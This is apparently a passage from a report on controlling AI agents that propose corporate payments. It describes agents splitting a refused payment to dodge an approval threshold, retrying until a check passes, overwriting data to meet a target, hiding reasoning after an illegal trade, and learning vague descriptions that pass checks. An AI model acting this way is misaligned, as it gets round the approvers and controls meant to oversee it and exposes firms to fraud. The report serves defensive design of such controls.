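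The banking test also shows the limits of this method. Planted instructions told the agent to send money to an attacker, and the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 test cases, the agent diverted the payment to someone already in the account's history. The gate let these payments through because the policy allowed payments to known payees.

Suppose the company in the 12 million dollar example keeps its 5 million dollar threshold. The agent proposes the full payment, and the rule check refuses it because no human approver has signed. The agent then splits the debt into three payments of 4 million dollars, as a dishonest clerk might, and perhaps describes them as instalments.

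A check on the total per invoice and payee catches the split, but possibly too late. If the check counts only money already released, the first payment brings the total to 4 million dollars and passes. The second would bring it to 8 million, so the check refuses it, but by then 4 million dollars has gone to the fraudster's account. To stop the first payment too, the check has to apply the threshold to the full amount of the invoice, so that an instalment of any size on a 12 million dollar invoice needs an approver.

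The agent could still avoid the approval limit if the firm groups payments in the wrong way when totalling them. A total per payee fails if the supplier has two entries in the company's records. A total per invoice fails if someone reissues the bill as three invoices, and a weekly total fails if the payments go out over a month. Careful firms group payments by legal owner and purchase order, and keep adding them up until the debt is settled. The drawback is that genuine instalment contracts also need approval, at least once for the whole schedule.

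*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent payments, lists splitting payments among twelve ways an attack on an agent can cause financial harm. It focuses mainly on payments kept below the thresholds for anti-money-laundering reports. Each payment looks plausible alone, and the harm builds up over time, so the survey recommends monitoring total exposure over days or weeks. American law prohibits splitting cash transactions to avoid the report that firms must file above 10,000 dollars, but splitting an invoice to avoid an internal limit may break only the company's own rules.

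### What repeated attempts do to the odds

A check can stop nearly every faulty proposal and still fail if the agent may keep trying. Let q be the probability that a faulty proposal passes on one attempt, and let n be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each faulty payment the model proposes has an independent 2 percent chance of passing the compliance check, the chance that at least one passes is about 33 percent after 20 attempts and just over 50 percent after 35.

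Repeated attempts at one payment are rarely independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qn), where each q is the chance that an attempt passes if all the earlier ones failed. Later chances may be lower or higher than the first.

The chances that a rejected payment passes on a later attempt fall to zero if the agent resubmits the same proposal to a fixed rule, because the rule returns the same result every time. They also fall if some faults are much harder to detect than others. Suppose one faulty payment in ten relies on an excellent forgery and passes a fraud model 20 percent of the time, while the other nine never pass. The average pass rate on the first attempt is still 2 percent, but twenty attempts raise it only to about 10 percent, because most of the payments that keep failing could never have passed.

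Useful feedback has the opposite effect. If every refusal teaches the agent something about the checks, its chance of passing them might start at 2 percent and grow by two percentage points with each attempt. The table compares the cases using invented values.

| Relation between attempts | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposal, fixed rule | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
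| A few faults that are hard to detect | 2% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Independent attempts | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Agent learns from each refusal | 2% | 27% | 69% | 99% |

A firm that measures its checks by submitting each faulty payment once would get 2 percent in all four cases. It has to test the whole loop, including the agent, to find out which case applies.

### Agents under a performance target

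How hard an agent looks for a workaround depends partly on its goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises an early demonstration, a trading simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning when it reported back. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues had models play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Developers have since replaced the models used in these studies, and later tests show that results vary widely between models.

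*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent works on a simulated company computer and has a target to meet. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes data quality corrections. A payment agent that edits a supplier record to clear a mismatch would be doing much the same thing.

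In the revised version of the study, which covers twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Newer versions were not always safer. GPT's rate rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5, while Gemini's fell from 55.6 percent in version 3.0 to 43.8 percent in 3.1 Pro. Only four of the scenarios concern finance, and other language models scored the runs without human verification, so the rates are better evidence of differences between models than of how often a payment agent would misbehave.

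Li and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own runs in a separate session. GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of its 17 violations as unethical, and Grok recognised 46 of its 49. This is encouraging for a company that wants a second model to review payments. Two copies of a model may misread the same forged letter, but if the second copy has no target to meet, it can often recognise a breach that the first committed to meet its own.

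In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) studied a setting closer to a treasury. Across 828 single decisions about trading, lending, wages and prices, eight models broke a rule in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of their actions. Every model refused when a user directly asked it to exceed a limit on investment size, but two of them exceeded the same limit in more than 90 percent of cases when given only a profit target.

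Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. In the portfolio task, the agent had to stay within a limit on its holdings. In the hiring task, it had to cut labour costs while still paying at least the minimum wage. The table gives violation rates for four of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Portfolio, periods 1–10 | Portfolio, periods 11–20 | Portfolio, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
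|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Average of eight | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 43.8% |

The portfolio violations began once no permitted trade could reach the target. Agents with a fixed target never broke the limit. GPT-5.4 broke rules in 0.3 percent of the single-decision portfolio cases, so a company that tested it only on separate decisions would have had no warning. The same model never paid an illegal wage, which suggests that good behaviour under one rule is weak evidence of good behaviour under another.

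*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) argues that agents can compromise safety because of pressure that arises within the task as permitted options run out, for instance because a tool keeps failing or a deadline leaves no time for a required check. When no permitted plan remains, the agent should decline and explain why, but the paper argues that agents tend to treat declining as failure. In its early tests on travel planning, longer tasks and unreliable tools led agents to satisfy fewer constraints, even without an attacker.

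A refusal can also leave an agent with no permitted way to follow its instructions. If it has been told to pay an invoice on time, but the invoice is due today and the only approver is on holiday, splitting the payment to avoid needing approval may be the only option that looks like success.

Pressure from people has a similar effect. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined claims of senior authority with urgent deadlines. GPT-5 completed 98.2 percent of tasks but scored 35.2 percent for following the rules, compared with 99.1 percent without pressure. On financial rules, five mostly older models scored between 12 and 40 percent. GPT-4o's compliance score also fell from 72.1 percent as a single agent to 38.5 percent in a hierarchical team, where each agent handled its own part of the task. Payment systems that divide reading, matching and proposing among several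 agents could have the same weakness.

*GAIN* (2026) found a more reassuring pattern. Under pressure, GPT-5 escalated between 54 and 72 percent of decisions to someone else, up from 31.3 percent. Compliance among people in the same test fell from 71.8 percent to between 42 and 52 percent. *GAIN* counts escalation as a separate outcome, which may explain part of the contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results for the same model. An agent that can easily hand a problem to a person may have less reason to bend a rule.

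None of these experiments tested payment splitting. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, the software carried out the forbidden trades, which a hard block would have stopped. The results are evidence about what agents will attempt. They matter most for soft warnings and for hard blocks that an agent can avoid by restructuring the payment.

### Limiting the loop

The simplest remedy is a limit on retries. If attempts are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of passing, a limit of three attempts reduces the overall chance from 33 percent over twenty attempts to about 6 percent. The limit may prevent few legitimate corrections. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that trials with a refusal had an average of 1.4 refused actions in the airline tests and 1.2 in retail. Attempts have to be counted per invoice, because an agent that gets three new attempts whenever it restarts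 has no real limit.

A limit on retries also exposes bad rules. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn a written policy into rules, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that also blocked the authentication tools, so no proposal could have satisfied it. Without a limit, an agent facing such a rule would keep trying until it gave up or found a way round it.

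Less specific reasons make the checks harder to learn, but Sankar and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, since agents without hints ran into more refusals and recovered fewer actions. Withholding hints may have slightly reduced policy violations. A model acting as judge found violations in 5.6 percent of runs without hints and 6.5 percent with them, though the difference could be due to chance. Vague reasons also protect little if the agent has already read the limits in its mandate.

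A compliance refusal probably works better when the reason given specifies the next permitted step and leaves out details of the boundary. The table gives some possible messages.

| Cause of refusal | Message likely to fail | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| Missing purpose code | "Payment refused" | "Purpose code missing. Copy it from the contract record." |
| No human approver | "Amount exceeds 5 million dollars" | "This invoice needs a human approver, however you divide it. Send it to the approval queue." |
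| New bank details | "Account not confirmed" | "Account on hold. The supplier team must confirm it by telephone. Do not propose another account." |

Some agents stop when plainly told to. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gave agents a harmless task on a server that displayed a notice refusing them access, although their credentials worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped because it gave the notice more weight than a claim in its instructions that the owner had given permission. A company can use such messages to reduce wasted attempts, but it still needs a hard block for agents that ignore them.

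A more direct way to deal with workarounds is to send a proposal to a person if the agent makes a material change after a refusal. The agent may correct a spelling or add a document and resubmit, but a person must review any change to the amount, payee, account, invoice or payment date. The same should apply to the purpose code unless software can trace it to the contract, because the code can determine which rules apply. A refused payment resubmitted as three payments of 4 million dollars would go to the approver immediately. So would honest corrections, such as an amount reduced by a forgotten credit note, and these could become a large part of the approver's work.

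A user's approval also needs to apply to one exact proposal and work only once, as it does in Sankar and colleagues' design. An agent then cannot get approval for a payment to the old account and use it for the new one.

The approver should also see every earlier attempt. A request for 4 million dollars looks ordinary by itself, but not when it follows a refused request for 12 million on the same invoice. Firms that adopt SAFR should already have much of this history in its audit log. The screen should show changes to the amount, payee and account first, so that a long list of trivial repairs doesn't hide them.

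### Reasons that a bank must keep secret

Financial firms sometimes cannot give the real reason for refusing a transaction. American rules require them to report suspicious transactions to the government and forbid them from telling the people involved that a report exists. Many other countries have similar bans on "tipping off", because a warned suspect could move the money or destroy evidence.

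Agents make it harder for a bank to hide its suspicions from a customer. Sankar and colleagues' system returns the failed rule and the supporting evidence, which is good practice when a confirmation is missing. If a bank did the same for a suspected money launderer, the reason would enter the context of the customer's own agent, and the customer could ask for it. A bank's internal agent can also leak the reason by repeating it in a message about the delay. The bank therefore has to keep its suspicions out of the context of any agent that communicates with customers.

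A vague message can also reveal that a bank has filed a report. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments in a month and has filed reports on 10 of them. If it explains the other 990 holds and writes "We cannot process this payment at present" only for those 10, anyone who receives that message can tell they are under suspicion. If it sends the same message for those 10 and 190 ordinary holds, only 5 percent of the recipients are under suspicion. But the 190 customers with innocent problems then get no help in fixing them, and their agents may try other amounts, accounts or payees.

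For these cases the bank can combine the neutral message with a hard stop, and tell the agent only that it must not resubmit and that a member of staff will take over. The stop has to cover the whole set of 200, because applying it only to the suspicious payments would identify them as clearly as an explanation would.

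## How compliance records change the model over time

Every proposed payment leaves a record of which checks it passed or failed, whether it caused an alert and whether a person overrode the system. Firms can use thousands of these records to change how the system handles later payments. This feedback works over weeks or months, while retries within one payment take seconds. The table shows four ways to use the records.

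| Use | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's internal parameters | A fraud model learns from last year's payments, each labelled good or bad |
| Reward | The parameters, through reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more frequent | An agent earns a point for each proposal that passes every check |
| Memory | Notes that an agent reads before starting a task | "This bank rejects invoices without a contract number" |
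| Thresholds | A limit or cut-off outside the model | The firm raises the risk score at which it stops a payment, because most alerts were false |

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommends that firms track when people override an AI system, look for patterns, and use them to refine both the system and the oversight process. Frequent overrides on one type of payment could mean that the model assesses it incorrectly, or that approvers are applying an unwritten rule.

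The FSB issued its final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* lists several changes, including a call for risk-based triggers for human approval, but does not mention override tracking. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version calls for firms to adapt their oversight and governance to what they learn from using AI. That is compatible with tracking overrides but less specific.

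### What a refused payment cannot show

To learn from a past payment, a model needs a label recording whether the payment was good or bad. Released payments often get one eventually. For example, if the 12 million dollars went to a fraudster, the real supplier would soon ask for its money. But if a rule check refuses the payment, the firm may never find out whether anything was wrong.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 using bail decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether they would have failed to appear in court. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Verification bias arises when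 doctors select only some patients for a definitive test and the rest get no confirmed diagnosis.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent or unlawful. The rules block 400 payments, including 60 of the bad ones, so the other 40 are among the 9,600 released. The firm must then decide how to treat the 400 blocked payments in its training data.

| Treatment of the 400 refusals | Payments in the data | Labelled bad | Apparent rate |
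|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9,600 | 40 | 0.42% |
| Label them all bad | 10,000 | 440 | 4.4% |
| Find the correct label for each | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If the firm leaves the refusals out, the model learns that 0.42 percent of payments are bad. That figure is correct for payments that have passed the rules, but the firm would be wrong to conclude from it that bad payments are rare and the rules unnecessary. Without the rules, it would release 100 bad payments instead of 40. The model could not easily replace the rules, since its training data would contain none of the frauds they stopped.

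Labelling every refusal as bad causes the opposite error. Of the 440 payments labelled bad, 340 are good. A model that copied the rules would appear to catch 400 of the 440 with no false alarms, but it would catch only 60 of the 100 that are actually bad, and 340 of the 400 payments it stopped would be good. If the firm later relaxed a rule it found too strict, the model might keep blocking the same suppliers.

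The first error has occurred in lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which testing a credit model on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Refused payments are easier to label than refused loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come into being only after acceptance. Loan repayment is the second kind, so a lender can get the label only by lending. But whether the account on a refused invoice belongs to the supplier is already a fact, and the company can usually check it by telephone without releasing any money.

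With money laundering, even a released payment may never get a reliable label. The customer has no reason to complain, and a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not hear what investigators concluded. When an analyst closes an alert as harmless, the bank has recorded the analyst's opinion, not a confirmed outcome. The labels for a money-laundering model can therefore be much less reliable than those for a fraud model trained on the same payments.

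*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also describes using a second model to predict the missing labels. This takes few resources, but a model trained only on released payments must extrapolate to the refused ones, which probably differ from anything in its training data.

### When the model changes the payments it learns from

A deployed model also affects which payments arrive next. Fraudsters who notice that the model stops large payments to new accounts may ask for smaller amounts, or wait until the account has a history. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) describes this problem mathematically. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about.

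Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a firm keeps retraining its model on the newest data. They call a model stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the main result, which implies that:

distance from the stable model after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before

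ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The loss is the error score that training minimises. β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges on the stable model. At 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance to that model to at most about 3 percent of its original size. At 0.9, the distance after five rounds is guaranteed only to fall to 59 percent or less, and at 1 or above, convergence is not guaranteed.

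The result applies to models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as some simple credit-scoring models, and does not generally cover the neural networks behind AI agents. A stable model can also perform poorly. If fraudsters have made their requests look like ordinary invoices, the best model for those data may stop very little fraud, and retraining will not change it. A model that accounts for how fraudsters react might lead to smaller losses.

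The theorem also assumes that the firm learns the outcome of every case. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of permitted models allows. Their example is easiest to read as a loan decision in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one adjustable number, which is zero or higher, and raising it favours B over A.

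When the model is trained on everyone, it sets the number to zero and treats the groups alike. At any number above zero, the lender accepts only group B. Since everyone in B repays, retraining pushes the number to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model estimates that group A has less than a 1 percent chance of repaying, and because the lender rejects everyone in A, it never sees the evidence that would correct this estimate. This happens even though applicants do not react to the model. The example is artificial and shows only how bad the error can get, but a payment model that blocks all new suppliers from one country could go wrong in the same way.

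Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the refused cases in training. They assign each refused case a range for the probability of a good outcome, and train the model against a pessimistic estimate within that range. For a simple linear model, the largest error this can add in one round of retraining is proportional to the share of cases refused times the average width of the range.

In the payment example, the rules refuse 4 percent of proposals. If the firm knows nothing about the refused proposals, the range for the share that are bad runs from 0 to 100 percent, and the total number of bad payments could be from 40 to 440. If a review shows that between 10 and 20 percent of refusals are bad, the total must lie between 80 and 120, and the limit on the error is ten times smaller. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. However, a firm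 loses the protection if it sets the range too narrowly.

### Training on careless approvals

A firm could treat its approvers' decisions as labels. Suppose approvers receive 1,000 payments, 50 of them bad, and reject 30 of the bad ones but approve the other 20. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would also miss 40 percent of the bad payments.

Training can compensate for some of the approvers' mistakes if they are random. If approvers reject 60 percent of payments that show a certain warning sign and almost no other payments, the model can learn that the sign matters, and the firm can set a cut-off that stops all payments with that sign. Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. If approvers trust long-standing suppliers and never check their new bank details, the model will learn from the records that a change of account at such a supplier is harmless, and it would then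 approve the 12 million dollar payment.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites medical research from 2022 in which differences in how doctors tested patients systematically biased the training labels. An approver who checks some suppliers more carefully than others would create a similar bias, because frauds that nobody looked for would enter the data as legitimate payments.

Override rates can also mislead. If approvers used to overrule the model on 1 percent of payments and now do so on 0.2 percent, the model may have improved or the approvers may have stopped checking. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. If these approvals become training labels, the model is learning partly from its own recommendations.

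The log should therefore record more than the decision, such as whether the approver telephoned the supplier, which documents they opened and whether they saw the model's recommendation before deciding. The firm can then train the model only on approvals that someone verified against an outside source. This leaves far fewer labels, but a few hundred verified decisions may be more useful than many thousands of unverified ones.

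### Rewarding an agent for passing

Rule checks give a result for every proposal within seconds, so a firm may be tempted to use them as a training reward. Suppose it gives its agent a point for each pass and deducts one for each refusal. In the example of 10,000 payments, the agent would gain points for 40 bad payments and lose points for 60 bad payments and 340 good ones.

The agent may respond by preparing better documents, which is what the firm wants. It may also learn to describe payments in whatever way passes most often. Suppose an accurate description of a certain type of cross-border payment passes 70 percent of the time and is always lawful. A vaguer description passes 95 percent of the time, but 40 in every 100 payments described that way are unlawful and still pass. An agent that earns one point for each pass and none for a refusal will come to prefer the vaguer description.

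An audit can change the agent's preference if the penalty is large enough. Let a be the chance that an auditor examines a payment, and let P be the number of points that the agent loses for an unlawful one. If the auditor always recognises unlawful payments, the accurate description earns more on average when:

0.70 > 0.95 − 0.40 × a × P

The product of a and P must exceed 0.625. If auditors examine 5 percent of payments, the penalty must be more than 12.5 times the reward for a pass. If they recognise only half of the unlawful payments they examine, the penalty must be more than 25 times the reward. An unlawful payment that auditors can never recognise carries no penalty, however high the firm sets P.

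Rewarding an agent for passing compliance checks can also discourage lawful business. The agent may learn to delay payments to a supplier whose name resembles one on a sanctions list, because those payments are often refused. The firm would see fewer refusals, but the supplier would be paid late.

Ling and colleagues saw agents break rules under profit targets, which indirectly supports this concern. But they did not retrain their agents, so the results do not show how quickly a payment agent would learn such habits from rewards. A safer reward would depend on independently verified outcomes and give credit for referring a doubtful payment to a person, so that the agent does not lose points by asking.

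### What the firm loses with the approver

A company that fully automates approval no longer receives labels from human approvers. It still has the results of its rule checks, which repeat any mistakes in the rules, and complaints, which arrive late and only when a victim notices the loss. If the approvers were careless, the company loses less information than the number of approvals suggests, but it still loses the occasional telephone call that reveals a type of fraud no rule describes.

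Another model could supply labels, but its errors may be related to the very thing the firm wants to measure. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines the use of AI-made labels to compare outcomes between two groups. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, then:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − FDR − FOR)

FDR is the share of cases labelled positive that are really negative, and FOR is the share labelled negative that are really positive. With an FDR of 10 percent and a FOR of 5 percent, the measured difference is 85 percent of the true one, and an analyst who knows both rates can correct it. If the errors are related to the outcome, the equation has extra terms that can raise or lower the result, and the two rates are no longer enough to correct it.

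Such errors are likely with large payments. Suppose 90 crude frauds cost 100,000 dollars each and 10 skilled ones cost 10 million each. A labelling model that finds all the crude frauds and misses all the skilled ones would find 90 percent of the cases, but the average loss in those cases would be 100,000 dollars, when the true average is 1.09 million. If the missed 10 percent were random, the average would be roughly right. A labelling model from another developer may well miss the same skilled frauds.

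### Sampling and weighting

The most direct remedy is for people to review a random sample of payments, including refused ones. Software should choose the sample, and reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the model's. The FSB draft recommends assigning the monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not help design it. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the payment file.

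Reviewing refusals takes fairly little work. If the firm checks 100 of its 400 refused payments, it can expect to find about 15 bad ones. The 95 percent margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the firm could estimate that the 400 refusals contain between 36 and 84 bad payments. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out the assumptions that all 400 are bad and that none are.

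Released payments need a much larger sample because so few are bad. If the firm reviews 500 of the 9,600 released payments, it can expect to find about two of the 40 bad ones and has a 12 percent chance of finding none. It would do better to review risky payments more often, then weight each reviewed payment by the inverse of its chance of review to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 600 of the released payments are large or go to new accounts, and 30 of the 40 bad payments are among them. The other 9,000 released payments include the remaining 10. The firm reviews 300 payments from each group, which is half of the first and one in 30 of the second. On average it finds about 15 bad payments, nearly all in the first group. Without weights, about 2.6 percent of released payments would appear to be bad, six times the true rate. With weights, each bad payment found in the first group counts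 as two and each in the second as 30, so the average estimate is the correct 40.

A single estimate can still be far off. The sample has about a 71 percent chance of containing none of the 10 bad payments in the second group, in which case the firm will estimate a total of around 30. If the sample contains one, the estimate will be around 60. The firm can reduce this noise by combining several months of reviews, provided that the pattern of fraud has not changed during those months.

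Weighting also depends on two conditions that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out for exact estimates. Every type of case must have some chance of being observed, and that chance must depend only on information in the data. A firm breaks the first condition if it never reviews sanctions refusals. It breaks the second if reviewers pick cases because of an unrecorded rumour. Random selection by software meets both, as long as every payment has a chance of selection and the firm records that chance.

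Some reviewed cases will remain uncertain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers patients whose chance of recovery cannot be observed because of decisions about their treatment. Experts estimate what would have happened to these patients, and the model's performance on them is assessed separately from its performance on patients with known outcomes. A bank could similarly assess its model separately on confirmed frauds and on transactions that its analysts only consider suspicious.

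### Testing and changing the system

The firm should set aside some of the reviewed payments as a test set and never use them for training, setting thresholds or writing the agent's memory. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a retrained model has become better at recognising bad payments or has only memorised old ones. Each supplier's payments should either all go into the test set or all stay out of it, because otherwise a model can recognise a fraud in the test set from a near-identical one in the training data.

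Even a well-made test set has limited precision. If it contains 40 bad payments and a model catches 32, the measured detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is too imprecise to show that a new model with a true rate of 85 percent is better. The set also becomes outdated, because it contains payments made under an earlier model and fraudsters adapt to the new one. The firm therefore needs a new random sample after each major change.

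Change control means the firm tests, approves and records a change before it takes effect. It should cover the rules and the model together, because only someone who knows which rules applied at the time can interpret a refusal. If the firm raises its approval threshold from $5 million to $20 million, many past refusals become misleading examples of what the model should avoid.

Suppose the firm introduces a new model and looser rules in the same month, and refusals fall from 400 to 250. To find out why, it can run the test set through both the old and new models under both the old and new rules. This shows how each change affects decisions on the same proposals, but not how the agent or outsiders will behave once the new version is in use. A limited release with small payments can show some of that behavior.

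The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank where an AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and staff review and approve each one before it goes live. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and half-year fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent from the same period a year earlier. Other changes at the bank, or among fraudsters, may explain part of the fall. Still, the arrangement shows that a firm can learn quickly from its records without letting the system change its own limits.

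Agents can also change without retraining. The FSB's final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' actions and capabilities may change when they get new tools or prompts. An agent that writes "instalments pass more easily" in its memory also changes its future proposals, even though its parameters and the firm's rules stay the same. The firm should save prompts, tools and memory with each version of the system, so that restoring an earlier version also removes any notes the agent has written since.

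## What human approvers catch and what they miss

In the 12 million dollar example, the supplier record already contains the false account number, so a human approver improves on the software only by adding something it lacks. The most valuable addition is information from outside the system, such as what the supplier says when someone calls its old telephone number.

An approver may also notice that a payment seems odd even though the rules permit it. For example, the supplier's treasurer may not have mentioned a new bank at a meeting last week, or the account may be in a country where the supplier has no office. Few companies write rules about such details, and they prove nothing, but they can be reason enough to call the supplier.

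The approver also has the authority to stop a payment that breaks no rule. Software releases any payment that passes its checks, but a person can hold the 12 million dollars just because the explanation for the new account is unconvincing.

Approval also delays payments. Even an approver who checks nothing may leave a payment in a queue overnight, giving the real supplier time to respond to a notice about its "new" account. Software could create the same delay by holding large payments for a day, and automated calls could replace some telephone checks. The case for human approval therefore depends heavily on how often approvers notice problems that no rule describes.

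### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

In February 2016, hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders travelled over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. The thieves, allegedly North Korean, took more than $101 million, according to a 2022 New York court ruling in *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking*.

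Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the hackers requested 951 million dollars in 35 orders. The New York Fed first rejected all 35 because they didn't name the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and resubmitted the orders, much as an AI agent revises a rejected proposal. Five orders, worth 101 million dollars, then went through automatically.

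A person reviewing those five orders before release would have had reason to be suspicious. Most of the hackers' orders were to individuals, and none of the 285 payments Bangladesh Bank had ordered in the previous eight months had gone to an individual. The bank had also averaged fewer than two orders per working day. The New York Fed looked for unusual patterns, but usually the day after a payment.

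The New York Fed held the other 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent, according to Fortune (2016). The review began because the address of a Philippine bank contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. Four of the five released orders contained the same word, but staff did not query them until the money had gone.

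New York Fed staff did notice the unusual payees. At the end of the first day they sent Bangladesh Bank a message about 12 of the payments. It was nearly 4 a.m. on a weekend in Dhaka, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's system so that messages could not get through. The staff sent two more messages through the same system the next day but tried no other channel. Holding the 30 orders still kept about 850 million dollars in the account while the messages went unanswered.

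A $20 million payment to Sri Lanka came back because of a spelling error. The receiving bank stopped it, according to the American criminal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and most of it was still missing when Das and Spicer wrote.

### Three errors at Citigroup

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 federal court decision, the easiest way to pay the interest in the bank's software was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required three settings, and the staff used only one.

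A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager in Delaware approved it. All three believed that one setting was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not state the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

The extra signatures gave little protection because all three reviewers shared a false belief about the software. Correlated errors are a problem for people as well as models.

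Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, and the bank got that money back only after an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2022.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million in the quantity field, creating a $444 billion order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the error in penalty notices published in 2024. A pop-up window contained 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest.

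Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually during the day, which had sold $1.4 billion worth when the trader cancelled the order. The regulators criticised the firm for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole order. This was a securities trade with no second approver, but it shows that a soft warning may achieve little when it lists one serious problem among hundreds of lines.

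In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with 81 trillion dollars instead of 280 dollars, the Financial Times reported the following year. Sanctions screening had held up some small payments, and an employee re-entered them through a rarely used screen whose amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros, and a second employee assigned to check the entry missed them. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit went through.

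The bank reversed the entry within hours. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have prevented any outgoing payment. The third employee caught an error that the checker had missed, probably in part because the error was easier to see in the bank's balances than on the entry screen.

### The Arup video call

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about 25 million US dollars in 2024 after fraudsters imitated its managers on a video call. According to Hong Kong police, an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee then made 15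 transfers to five bank accounts.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but a more convincing forgery changed their mind. The fraudsters had arranged the video call that seemed to provide independent confirmation. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have been a better check. A hard block on large totals to new payees could also have limited the loss, even with the employee convinced.

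These five cases cannot show how often approvers catch bad payments, because spectacular failures lead to lawsuits and news reports, while a clerk who phones a supplier and cancels a payment usually appears in neither. Experiments give a better idea of the rates, although few of them involve payments.

### Rare errors

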